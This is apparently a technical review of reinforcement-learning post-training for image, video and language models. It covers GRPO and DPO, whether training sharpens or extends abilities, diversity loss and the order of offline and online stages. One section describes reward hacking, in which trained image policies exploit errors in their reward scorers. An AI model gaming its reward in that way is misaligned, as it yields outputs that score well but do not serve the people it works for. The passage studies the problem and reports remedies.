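With two correct images out of 32, pass@1 is 6% and pass@8 is 44%. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), if pass@1 rises but pass@k at large $k$ does not, training has mainly moved probability between outputs the model could already produce. If pass@k at large $k$ also rises, the range of outputs the model can produce has grown. A claim that a model never succeeds depends on how many attempts were made. At 95% confidence, a model that fails 32 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 8.9%, and one that fails 128 times in a row could have a rate of up to 2.3%.

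On-policy sampling can expose a failure even when no sample succeeds. If all eight images in a group show a wrong grip, a reviewer can learn from them, but GRPO has no correct grip to reinforce. An offline update could still use those images if someone paired them with an image of a correct grip.

### How rare a success can be

A policy with success rate $p$ produces at least one success in a group of $G$ with probability $1-(1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, about one group in 13 contains a success at a success rate of 1%, one in 125 at 0.1%, and one in 1,250 at 0.01%. Larger groups contain successes more often, but the policy still generates an average of 100 images per success at a rate of 1% and 10,000 at 0.01%.

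Progress is hardest at the start and speeds up as successes become more frequent. If early updates raise the success rate from 1% to 5%, the share of groups of eight with at least one success rises to 34%. If the policy never succeeds on a prompt, it can improve on that prompt only through what it learns from other prompts.

### Flow-GRPO, skill by skill

That kind of transfer happens in an image model, but not for every skill. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) examined the published Flow-GRPO checkpoint that had raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. They asked how much of this gain was already present in the original model's samples. Both models generated 32 images for each of 553 prompts not used in training, starting from the same 32 noise samples. An image counted as correct only if it met every part of the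 prompt, including the exact number of objects. The average share of correct images rose from 0.51 to 0.91.

| Skill | pass@1, before and after | pass@32, before and after | Original samples needed to match one from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.99, 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55, 0.94 | 0.99, 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71, 0.89 | 0.96, 0.97 | 5 |
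| Colours on the right objects | 0.37, 0.79 | 0.90, 0.98 | 8 |
| Spatial relations | 0.16, 0.94 | 0.69, 1.00 | More than 128 |

First-attempt accuracy improved on every skill. On the first four skills, the number of prompts the model could solve within 32 attempts hardly changed, so Zhang and Liu classify them as sharpened. However, the original model already solved 347 of the 353 prompts for these skills within 32 attempts, so that number had almost no room to grow. Most of the first-attempt gains were also available without training. Using the GenEval judge to select the best of eight images from the original model recovers about 90% of the improvement on the five skills other than spatial relations, and 41% on spatial relations, but it requires generating eight times as many images.

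The main evidence that training extends what the model can do comes from prompts about spatial relations. The original model failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 prompts, including ordinary ones such as "a cup left of an umbrella". On those 31 prompts, 93% of the trained model's images were correct. The original model still failed on 11 of them when given 128 attempts, and on those 11, 92% of the trained model's images were correct.

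But "practically never" is too strong for many of these prompts. Across the 31, the original model drew both objects and placed them correctly in 56 of 3,968 images, or 1.4%. At that rate, 29% of groups of 24, the size Flow-GRPO used, would contain a success. A better argument that training extended what the model could do is that the final success rate on relation prompts hardly depended on the starting rate. Relation prompts that the original model never solved in 32 attempts ended at 0.93, and those it had solved 9 to 16 times ended at 0.95. On the other skills, the same two groups of prompts ended at 0.31 and 0.93. If training had only redistributed probability among each prompt's own images, the starting rate should have mattered for relations too.

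Zhang and Liu propose that many relation prompts fail for the same reason: the model's arrangement of objects depends little on words such as "left of". Successes on some prompts change parameters that all the prompts share, so prompts without any successes improve as well. The policy can't search more widely on a hard prompt, because the noise strength in Flow-GRPO is fixed. This account fits the results, but they did not measure whether updates from different prompts change the parameters in the same direction.

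They also trained models of their own to see which kind of gain comes first. The training prompts used 60 of GenEval's 80 object types, and one run practised only spatial relations. After 26,000 images, the gain was worth only one or two extra attempts by the original model. After 78,000, the model had begun to solve prompts on which the original had failed every time:

| Relation prompts | pass@1, before and after 78,000 images | Success rate on prompts the original never solved |
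|---|---|---|
| Both objects in the training vocabulary | 0.17, 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Neither object in the training vocabulary | 0.17, 0.40 | 0.14 |

An early rise in reward is not evidence that a model is acquiring a new ability. The new ability depended on practice with particular objects but not with particular prompts, since the model did as well on nine prompts that never appeared in training as on the fifty that did. Another 17,000 images brought no further progress, for unknown reasons. Each run used a single seed, and the judge that measured success also supplied the reward.

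A Flow-GRPO checkpoint trained to write text in images showed both effects. Its pass@1 rose from 0.19 to 0.64 and its pass@32 from 0.79 to 0.97. Of the 42 phrases that the original model had never written correctly, it wrote 37 correctly at least once, though its average success rate on the 42 was only 0.35.

### Sharpening or extension in language models

The same argument has divided research on mathematical reasoning since 2025. Recent evidence for sharpening comes from results in which the trained model's advantage disappears or reverses as the number of attempts per problem grows. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, so with 64 attempts the model solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning.

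Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts the original and trained models both scored about 61%. This may overstate the original model's ability, because its answers varied more and so were more likely to include a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

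Their other experiments show that the trained model's choices helped more than the level curves suggest. In one, the untrained model wrote the solutions, but the trained model's preferred token was substituted wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. At 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model. Its lead over the untrained model was nearly as large but not statistically significant. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut pass@1 to 4.5%.

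Zhang and colleagues also tried sharpening without any reward, by sampling from the untrained model's distribution raised to the fourth power. This gave no consistent gain on AIME. But this sampling favours outputs to which the model already gives high probability, right or wrong, while reinforcement learning favours outputs that score well. The result therefore doesn't show that the trained model's solutions were new, and the researchers don't conclude that they were.

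The best evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities comes from an artificial task in which every step can be checked. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used GRPO to reward it for reducing a long string to the right final symbol. Harder problems required shortcuts, because applying one rule at a time would exceed the model's 256-token limit. On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, although its original training data contained no such combined steps. Similar training let Qwen3-4B simplify logical circuits in ways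 that it had rarely managed in 1,024 attempts.

The experiment also shows how training on failures helps. A comparison method used the same prompts but only imitated successful attempts. It improved faster at first and then levelled off. Some successful attempts contained invalid steps that happened to lead to the right symbol, and imitation copied these too. GRPO also trained on the failures, where invalid steps were more common, and this made such steps rarer.

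Evidence from realistic tasks is more limited. *KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, reports that the trained model's best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in sixteen, and presents this as evidence of new abilities. But sixteen attempts is a small sample, since a model that fails all of them could still have a success rate as high as 17% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

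How much a model must already know is also in dispute. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models that had learned single functions, such as $f$ and $g$, then learned to compute $f(g(x))$ through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a different result with chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning taught the model to solve chains of three to five if the earlier training data included chains of two, but brought no improvement if the data included only single problems.

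*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) cites research suggesting that both sides are right under different conditions. Abilities grow when the original model has room to improve and the training tasks are difficult, but not too difficult for it to learn from. The image results fit this, because the model had room to improve on spatial relations and succeeded often enough to learn from its successes. Sharpening is the safer expectation for a new task, and that is enough for the third premise, because a model can be capable of producing an output that is missing from the dataset.

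### When every rollout fails

Successes can be too rare, as with the web agent in *MAG* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model with nine billion parameters to complete tasks on websites, such as finding a shop's most popular search term, and to write a short instruction for a human user at every step. Imitating verified demonstrations taught the model the required output format, raising the share of valid steps from 19% to 98%, but the share of test tasks it completed fell slightly, from 8.0% to 6.9%.

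Ten runs of plain GRPO, with different rewards, task orders and penalties, produced no lasting improvement. In most groups all six attempts failed, so the advantages were zero. Discarding such groups, as DAPO does, would not have helped, because on most tasks the model never succeeded.

The team's solution was to import successes from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, which attempted each of the 407 training tasks twice and completed 139 of them at least once. For those 139 tasks, the team added up to two of GPT-5.5's verified attempts to the six made by the model being trained. If all six fail and both imported attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The team did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. After ten rounds of training, the model completed 13.2% of the test tasks, and its pass@6 rose from 14.4% to 21.3%.

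Gan and colleagues describe this as new capability and not just sharpening, but six attempts are too few to tell. The gain is small, 23 completed test tasks instead of 12, and comes from a single run. A version of the agent that clicked on pixel positions instead of numbered page elements improved only from 7.5% to 8.0%. The ten earlier training attempts were not a controlled comparison, because most used a less reliable judge and all measured success on changing batches of training tasks. However, the number of groups with both successes and failures closely followed the supply of imported attempts, which supports the explanation. The discoveries in this case came from the stronger model's attempts, which were off-policy data.

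Bamba, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *XRPO*, use no stronger model. Their variant of GRPO, for mathematics and programming, spends more rollouts on prompts at the edge of the model's ability. Every prompt first gets four rollouts. Two further rounds distribute the remaining budget in proportion to a priority score:

$$\Pi = s\left(\frac{t_{n-1}}{\sqrt{n}} - \frac{t_n}{\sqrt{n+1}}\right) + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{n}}$$

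Here $n$ is the number of rollouts for the prompt so far, $s$ is the standard deviation of their rewards, $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, and $T$ is the number of rollouts allocated in the round. The first term estimates how much one more rollout would narrow the confidence interval around the prompt's average reward. With a 95% interval, it is 0.20 for a prompt with two successes in four rollouts, 0.17 for one success in four, and zero if all four succeeded or all four failed. The second term is a bonus for prompts with few rollouts. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $T = 64$, it adds 0.10 to each of these scores.

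If all of a prompt's rollouts have failed, XRPO shows the model up to two similar problems it solved earlier in training, with their solutions. In a preliminary test, such examples let Qwen3-1.7B solve 15% to 20% of the prompts it had failed on every previous attempt. XRPO also gives extra credit to correct answers to which the model assigned a low probability.

On three mathematics competitions, Qwen3-1.7B reached an average pass@1 of 35.1% with XRPO and 33.2% with GSPO. Taking the most common of 32 answers raised the scores to 45.6% and 41.1%. In a separate test on four competitions, spreading the rollouts evenly over the prompts lowered pass@1 from 37.8% to 35.1%, so part of the benefit comes from choosing which prompts get more rollouts. These measures show that the model became more reliable, but they don't show that it can do anything new. The method also depends on the model having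 already solved a similar problem, which the web agent had rarely done.

### High scores for bad outputs

Sampling finds errors in the reward function as easily as it finds good outputs. When a policy learns to exploit these errors, researchers call it reward hacking.

In Flow-GRPO, the KL penalty preserved one of the original model's mistakes but prevented much larger damage on other prompts. Asked for "a purple bear", the original model draws a purple toy, which the detector used for the reward classifies as a teddy bear instead of a bear. The checkpoint trained with the penalty still draws toys and fails. The checkpoint trained without it draws an animal and succeeds every time, but all its images have the same pale background, which the reward does not measure. It also got worse by more than 0.1 on ten of the 553 prompts, compared with one for the checkpoint trained with the penalty.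 On "a white sandwich", the original model succeeded 28% of the time, the checkpoint without the penalty 3%, and the one with the penalty 84%.

Errors can also come from the evaluation. One of Gan and colleagues' plain GRPO runs appeared to gain 24 points while a temporary judge was giving inflated scores. On a proper re-evaluation, the model completed 6% of tasks.

Liu, He and Li survey other remedies for image models. GARDO applies an extra penalty to outputs with uncertain scores, and gradually updates the reference policy so that the penalty does not limit real improvement. DDRL keeps the policy close to offline data by penalising the KL divergence from the data to the policy, which grows when the policy stops producing things that the data contain. The usual KL penalty, computed in the other direction, is less sensitive to such losses. Other teams add a second reward model to detect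 visual defects.

### Images that become alike

A policy can also improve its score by producing less variety. Zhang and Liu measured the average difference between eight images for the same prompt, using features from a vision model. This difference fell from 0.36 to 0.24 after Flow-GRPO, even with the KL penalty, and from 0.39 to 0.22 on spatial relations, where the model settled on one stereotyped layout. Part of the fall is harmless, because wrong images differ from one another in many ways and the trained model produces fewer of them. But the model can learn from a group only about features that differ between the group's images, so lost variety also limits what later sampling can find.

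GRPO favours common solutions even when rare ones are equally good. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) attributes this to how credit adds up across samples. Suppose five of eight images show a correct grip seen from above, one shows a correct grip seen from the side, and two are wrong. Each correct image has an advantage of 0.58, so the view from above receives 2.89 in total and the side view 0.58. Over many updates, this can cause the model to stop producing the side view.

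ExPPO gives more credit to correct answers that the policy considered unlikely, mainly on prompts where few attempts succeed. It never turns a positive advantage into a negative one. Three language models were more likely to produce at least one correct answer in several attempts after training with ExPPO than after training with GRPO, with or without a bonus for randomness. At the largest numbers of attempts, however, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B remained competitive.

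For image models, the remedies mostly reward variety directly. Liu, He and Li report these results:

| Method | What it changes | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseGRPO | Sorts each group's images into clusters and gives a bonus to those in small clusters | 13–18% more variety at equal quality |
| DRIFT | Selects samples differently, varies the prompts and reshapes the reward | 9–43% more variety at equal reward |
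| DisCo | Penalises similar faces in pictures of several people | 98.6% distinct faces, against less than 50% before |

The type of divergence in the penalty seems to matter less. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (Chiang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual KL penalty, its reverse and the symmetrical Jensen–Shannon divergence. With the image model Janus-7B on one benchmark, the average similarity between images for the same prompt was between 0.902 and 0.904 for all three. The Jensen–Shannon version scored slightly higher on most quality measures.

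Any fixed penalty can be too weak to preserve variety. Suppose that the reference policy uses two solution methods equally often and that one earns 0.1 more reward. The best policy under the KL penalty then uses the better method 92% of the time with $\beta = 0.04$ and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.01$. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of this result. In their experiments with language models, accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly under GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and GRPO with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative strategies.

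One proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, has another model write several possible approaches to each training problem. The policy tries all of them, and an extra term in the loss keeps any one approach from becoming too dominant. Accuracy was up to 13.4 points higher than with the other methods, and training remained stable on the 2026 AIME problems, where all the others eventually collapsed.

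## Which stage should come first

Developers have built large systems with either stage first. A model learns little from group-based sampling when every attempt fails, so starting with an offline stage that raises the success rate could make the online stage more productive. But preference pairs are most useful when they show mistakes the model still makes, and online training changes those mistakes, which is a reason to run the offline stage second.

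### Two perfect stages

In theory, the order need not matter. Suppose that each stage finds the exact solution of the penalised objective, and that its reference policy is the model it started from. An offline stage with reward $r_1$ and an online stage with reward $r_2$ then each multiply the probabilities by a factor of their own:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r_1(x,y)/\beta_1}\; e^{r_2(x,y)/\beta_2}$$

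Swapping the factors does not change the final result, even if the two rewards measure different qualities. In the example of the waving hands, an offline stage with $\beta = 0.5$ raises the share of normal hands from 40% to 83%, and an online stage with $\beta = 1$ then raises it to 93%. In the opposite order, the share is 64% after the first stage and 93% after the second.

Any effect of order must therefore come from the ways real training falls short of this ideal. Runs stop early, groups miss rare outputs, and a preference file covers only some of what the model can produce. The choice of reference policy also matters. If the second stage keeps the original model as its reference, its exact solution contains only the second factor. In the example, running the online stage second would give 64% instead of 93%, because the penalty would pull the model away from what it had learned offline.

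### Offline training as a warm-up

In *InternVL3.5*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) train offline first, an approach they call Cascade RL. InternVL3.5 is a family of open models, with one billion to 241 billion parameters, that answer questions about images. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, each model goes through an offline stage and then an online one. The offline stage trains on about 200,000 preference pairs with MPO, which adds quality and imitation losses to DPO. The online stage trains on about 70,000 questions with GSPO, the variant of GRPO that uses one ratio per answer, and has no KL penalty.

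The offline dataset included several stored answers to each question, which the team used to estimate how hard the question was. For the online stage, they kept questions whose stored answers were 20% to 80% correct and added others from newer datasets. At a success rate of 20%, a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer 97% of the time, so few groups are wasted. However, these rates were measured on the stored answers, not on the model after its warm-up. If the warm-up raises the model's success rate on an easy question from 80% to 95%, the chance that all 16 answers are correct rises from 3% to 44%.

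Better rollouts are one of several arguments for this order. Wang, Gao and colleagues collect the offline answers before training starts, so the policy can't gradually adapt its answers to loopholes in the scoring. Several models can also share the stored answers, which reduces the compute needed per model to generate them. They also report that stronger models train more steadily online, and that a model warmed up with MPO reaches a higher score in fewer online steps.

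Both stages helped at each of the eight model sizes for which they report separate results. On the average of seven reasoning benchmarks, MPO added between 1.7 and 3.7 points, and the online stage added another 2.9 to 9.6. For the model with eight billion parameters, they also compared costs:

| Training after fine-tuning | GPU hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 |
| MPO | about 300 | 56.3 |
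| GSPO, one pass | about 5,500 | 57.3 |
| GSPO, two passes | about 11,000 | 58.2 |
| MPO, then GSPO | about 5,800 | 60.3 |

The warm-up added about 5% to the hours needed for one GSPO pass and raised the score by three points. A second GSPO pass took 5,500 hours and added 0.9 points. The warm-up's benefit varied by benchmark. On MathVision, a mathematics benchmark, the score was 56.8 with the warm-up and 51.6 without it, but on MMMU, a test of university-level questions in many subjects, a single GSPO pass scored slightly higher without the warm-up.

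The model trained in two stages learned from 200,000 preference pairs that the GSPO-only models never saw, so some of its lead may come from the extra data rather than from the warm-up itself. The team did not run the stages in reverse order, so this comparison does not show how that order would perform.

### Both orders on one model

A follow-up study from the same laboratory dealt with both problems. Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *A Cascade Reinforcement Learning Strategy for Efficiently Enhancing the Reasoning Ability*, trained the four-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model on about the same number of answers in every main comparison. Two-stage runs spent half of the data on each stage. The scores are for M3CoT, the test of reasoning about images on which MPO had earlier done well:

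| Training | Score | GPU time, relative to GSPO alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | – |
| Imitation alone | 67.0 | 5% |
| MPO alone | 70.8 | 5% |
| GSPO alone | 72.0 | 100% |
| MPO, then GSPO | 72.2 | 41% |
| GSPO, then MPO | 70.0 | 44% |

Most of the study's tables give GPU time in hours, but one gives the same figures in thousands of hours. Hours are more plausible, because with the larger unit the GSPO run would have used 15 times as much GPU time as two passes on the eight-billion-parameter model. The ratios between the figures are the same in either unit.

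GSPO alone took about 2.5 times as long as MPO followed by GSPO and scored about the same. Wang, Pu and colleagues conclude that the two-stage method reaches a higher performance ceiling in half the training time. The time saving is clear, but the two-stage method's lead of 0.2 points is too small to establish a higher ceiling. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 16, which would be expected to help, lowered the GSPO score by 0.3 points.

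The reverse order, GSPO then MPO, scored lower than MPO alone and took almost nine times as much GPU time. Its score was lower partly because the GSPO stage contributed little. On half of the data, GSPO took 14 times as long as MPO but reached only 63.4, compared with 68.0 for MPO. The MPO stage that followed GSPO then added 6.6 points, so finishing offline did not damage the model's score on this test.

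The experiment provides only limited evidence about running online training first. GSPO needed the full dataset to reach 72.0, and a second pass over the same half of the data took it only to 67.3. The study did not test MPO after a full GSPO run, which would be closer to how a team would use an offline stage for final corrections.

Results for other combinations of algorithms also mostly favour offline first:

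| Methods | Offline first | Online first |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and GRPO | 69.9 | 70.1 |
| DPO and GSPO | 71.6 | 68.1 |
| MPO and GRPO | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| MPO and GSPO | 72.2 | 70.0 |

The exception is DPO with GRPO, a combination image teams commonly use, where the order made almost no difference. The type of warm-up also mattered, since imitation followed by GSPO scored 71.3, about a point less than MPO followed by GSPO. Using the full dataset for the MPO stage instead of half left the final score unchanged at 72.1, so a short warm-up was enough.

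Wang, Pu and colleagues also varied how much of the training was offline, always with the offline stage first:

| Offline to online | Score | GPU time, relative to GSPO alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 0 | 70.8 | 5% |
| 1.5 to 0.5 | 71.4 | 29% |
| 1.0 to 1.0 | 72.2 | 41% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 72.3 | 77% |
| 0 to 2.0 | 72.0 | 100% |

Raising the online share from half to three quarters nearly doubles the compute and adds 0.1 points. A team with limited compute might reasonably use MPO alone, which gains 13.3 points over the starting model, compared with 14.7 for the equal split.

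The gap between the methods also depends on the number of answers sampled per question. With eight answers, MPO scored 67.6 and GSPO scored 63.7. GSPO scored higher than MPO only with 16.

### What the last stage does to other skills

M3CoT alone hides a difference between ending offline and ending online. It shows up on two tests outside the training domain, MMMU and MathVerse, a test of mathematics problems with diagrams:

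| Training | M3CoT | MMMU | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 62.3 | 42.4 |
| Imitation alone | 67.0 | 59.6 | 39.8 |
| MPO alone | 70.8 | 60.7 | 44.2 |
| GSPO alone | 72.0 | 63.3 | 43.5 |
| GSPO, then MPO | 70.0 | 60.4 | 43.5 |
| MPO, then GSPO | 72.2 | 62.8 | 44.8 |

On MMMU, every run that ended with offline training scored below the starting model, and both runs that ended with GSPO scored above it. This may be because offline training pulls the model towards the style of the stored answers, and online training, which uses the model's own answers, undoes some of this. The MathVerse results fit the pattern less well, since MPO alone beat GSPO alone there.

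Imitation lowered both scores, which suggests that the risk comes more from copying answers than from offline training in general. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that answer questions about medical images. Fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning improved results on test questions like those in training but weakened transfer to others, so the main experiments omit that stage. The fine-tuning used no rejected answers, so this result doesn't rule out a warm-up with preference pairs.

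In an earlier experiment, *Mixed Preference Optimization* (Gou and Nguyen, 2024) tested a warm-up with preference pairs on a chat model. Its method shares MPO's full name but is otherwise unrelated to it. Gou and Nguyen sampled two answers per prompt from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B and scored them with a reward model. They first trained with DPO on the pairs whose scores differed clearly. They then used PPO, the older online algorithm, on the remaining prompts, with the DPO model as the reference policy.

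On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, the average reward was 2.80 with DPO followed by PPO, 2.51 with PPO alone and 1.50 with DPO alone. But PPO had trained on the same reward model that produced these averages, so the comparison favours the runs that included PPO. The result also depended on how the researchers divided the data. When they lowered the threshold for a clear difference, DPO followed by PPO averaged 2.22, less than PPO alone.

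### How image teams divide the work

The developers of the image generators Qwen-Image and LongCat-Image also start offline, with a large DPO stage followed by a small GRPO stage.

For Qwen-Image, the team generates several images per prompt from different starting noise, and annotators pick the best and the worst. Some prompts come with a reference image, and if the generated images are clearly worse than it, the annotators mark the worst one as rejected. The GRPO stage comes next and uses the Flow-GRPO method. Together, the two stages raised the model's GenEval score from 0.87 to 0.91, with the largest gain in object position, from 0.76 to 0.87.

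The LongCat-Image team generates six images per prompt and has annotators rate each from 1 to 5. It discards images rated 3 and pairs those rated 4 or 5 with those rated 1 or 2, so that every pair differs clearly. DPO runs for 4,000 steps, mainly to reduce common structural faults, while GRPO runs for only 300.

Neither team reports a run in the reverse order, and Qwen-Image's GenEval scores don't separate the effects of the two stages. Their choice to run DPO first therefore shows what large teams find practical, not which order gives better images. It is also a natural choice, because 4,000 steps of DPO could easily overwrite the effects of 300 earlier steps of GRPO.

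### Preference pairs as the last stage

*TeleBoost* (2026), a framework for training video generators, runs GRPO before DPO. After supervised fine-tuning, GRPO trains the model on qualities that automatic scorers can measure, such as picture quality, smooth motion and agreement with the prompt. DPO comes last and is meant to teach qualities that are hard to score, such as pacing, composition and natural movement, and to repair side effects of the GRPO stage.

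The DPO stage uses preference pairs from three sources:

- **The model's own errors.** The GRPO model generates several videos for a prompt, and a set of automatic judges ranks them. The team keeps pairs with similar content but clearly different quality, such as one video with natural motion and another in which an object collapses.
- **Damaged videos.** The chosen video is a good real or generated one. To make the rejected video, the team reverses the frames, shuffles them or freezes the picture.
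- **Expert judgements.** Human experts compare videos for consistent lighting, a logical story and emotional tone. This set is smaller than the others.

Only the expert judgements directly express the human taste that is supposed to justify a final DPO stage. Automatic judges label the pairs from the model's own errors, much as they supply the GRPO rewards. These pairs are useful because they show what the current model gets wrong.

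The damaged videos, by contrast, may show faults that the model never produces, such as smoke flowing back into a chimney. Every pair has the same weight when DPO starts, so a pair with one of these faults counts as much as a pair with a frequent one.

The team resets the reference policy to the GRPO model before DPO begins. If the fine-tuned model were the reference, the penalty would pull the policy back towards its behaviour before GRPO, as in the example where the first stage's factor disappeared. A low penalty strength $\beta$ led to visual degeneration, and a high one kept the model from correcting established faults, so the team starts with a high value and lowers it slightly during DPO.

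Putting the online stage first also depends on that stage improving the model. In one of the team's image-to-video experiments, plain GRPO lowered the score it was training on from 2.67 to 2.07, while a modified version that gives less weight to unreliable rewards raised it to 2.69. If the online stage failed as plain GRPO did, the final DPO stage would have to repair the model instead of refining it.

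In blind comparisons with the open video model Wan2.2, people clearly preferred the finished model. The shares below follow from the published win rates and margins:

| Aspect | Preferred TeleBoost | No difference | Preferred Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Motion | 42% | 40% | 18% |
| Agreement with the prompt | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Visual quality | 15% | 75% | 10% |

These results compare the whole pipeline with a model that had none of these stages, so they do not show that DPO belongs at the end, or even that it helped. The separate experiments in *TeleBoost* test parts of the fine-tuning and GRPO stages, but not DPO or the order of GRPO and DPO. The largest gains on individual aspects were in motion and agreement with the prompt, both of which GRPO also targets.

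One experiment tests order, but only within the online stage. On a video model with 1.3 billion parameters, the team rewarded picture quality first, then smooth motion and finally agreement with the prompt. The resulting model scored 80.2 on the VBench benchmark, compared with 79.8 when the team used all the rewards together and 79.6 for the original model.

### Checkable answers, taste and the age of the pairs

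Part of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. A benchmark question has a right answer, so the online reward measures nearly the same thing as the final test, which is a good reason to optimise it last. Automatic scores for a video's pacing are only rough substitutes for human judgement, because there is no right answer to check against. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on a single preference score, the score rose but the images took on an oily look, a fault that would remain in the released model if training ended there.

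Preference pairs could correct the oily look afterwards, but only if some of the rejected images have it. Pairs collected before the online stage would probably contain few such images, because the model had not yet learned to make them. When the pairs are collected may therefore matter as much as when the offline stage runs.

The image and video teams run the stages in opposite orders, but both try to match the pairs to the model that DPO is about to train. LongCat-Image's developers sample pairs from their fine-tuned model, and *TeleBoost* takes many of its pairs from the GRPO model. InternVL3.5's models instead share a file of stored answers. If the reversed runs by Wang, Pu and colleagues used such a file, their MPO stage trained the model partly on mistakes it had already stopped making. Tang and colleagues found that offline training suffers when the data no longer match the current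 policy. The low score for GSPO followed by MPO could then be due to old pairs rather than to finishing with offline training.

A fairer test would start with a model that has completed a full online stage. It would train one copy on the old pairs and another on an equal number of new pairs sampled from that model, then compare both with a model trained offline first. For images and video, people would have to judge the results, because scoring them with the online reward would favour the order that ends with online training. None of the experiments above makes this comparison.

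Fresh pairs also cost more because they are harder to reuse. InternVL3.5 used one file of stored answers for models of many sizes, but pairs that show one model's errors lose some of their value as soon as the team changes its online stage. Annotators can't start on fresh pairs until the online stage has finished.

The best order may also change as models improve. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a language model trained in a series of reinforcement learning stages, each for a different kind of task. The team had to rearrange the stages because better fine-tuning data and harder tasks had changed the model's behaviour since the previous version. They were ordering tasks rather than offline and online methods, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to both. A model that fails most of its attempts has much to gain from an offline warm-up. The gain is smaller if the model already succeeds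 often, and its developers may do better to spend their annotation budget on the faults that remain after online training.

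## Whether two separate stages are needed

Teams that train in two stages usually run DPO on a stored dataset and GRPO on fresh outputs, but the DPO loss doesn't require stored data. A team can sample two outputs from the current model, have a reward function pick the better one, and train on that pair immediately. If this works as well as GRPO, the freshness of the data matters more than the choice of loss, and one stage could replace the two.

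### Refreshing the model that generates the data

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, reduced the contrast between offline and online training to a single number. They used two copies of a language model, one to train and one to generate answers. After every $s$ updates, they copied the trained parameters into the generator. The size of $s$ distinguishes four versions of DPO:

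| Version | When the generator gets new parameters | Updates between refreshes |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never | No refresh |
| Iterative | After each pass through the prompts | About 4,000 |
| Semi-online | After a smaller, fixed number of updates | 100 or 10 |
| Online | After every update | 1 |

The last column applies to their mathematics experiment, which used about 257,000 training problems in batches of 64. They tested every version except the iterative one.

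DPO uses a third copy of the model, the reference policy. Refreshing it changes the loss but not the data. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO scored 50 with a frozen reference and 73 with one refreshed every 200 updates. A new reference resets each pair's margin to zero, so pairs that had almost stopped affecting training regain their effect. An experiment that refreshes the generator and the reference together can't show which of the two helped.

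### Scores at different refresh intervals

Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the mathematics experiment, a program checked each answer against the known solution, and each preference pair combined a random correct answer with a random wrong one. In the chat experiment, a reward model scored answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and each pair combined the best answer with the worst. They ran GRPO fully online and didn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation.

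The first two columns of scores are for mathematics tests and the last two for chat benchmarks. GPT-4-1106 judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
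| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

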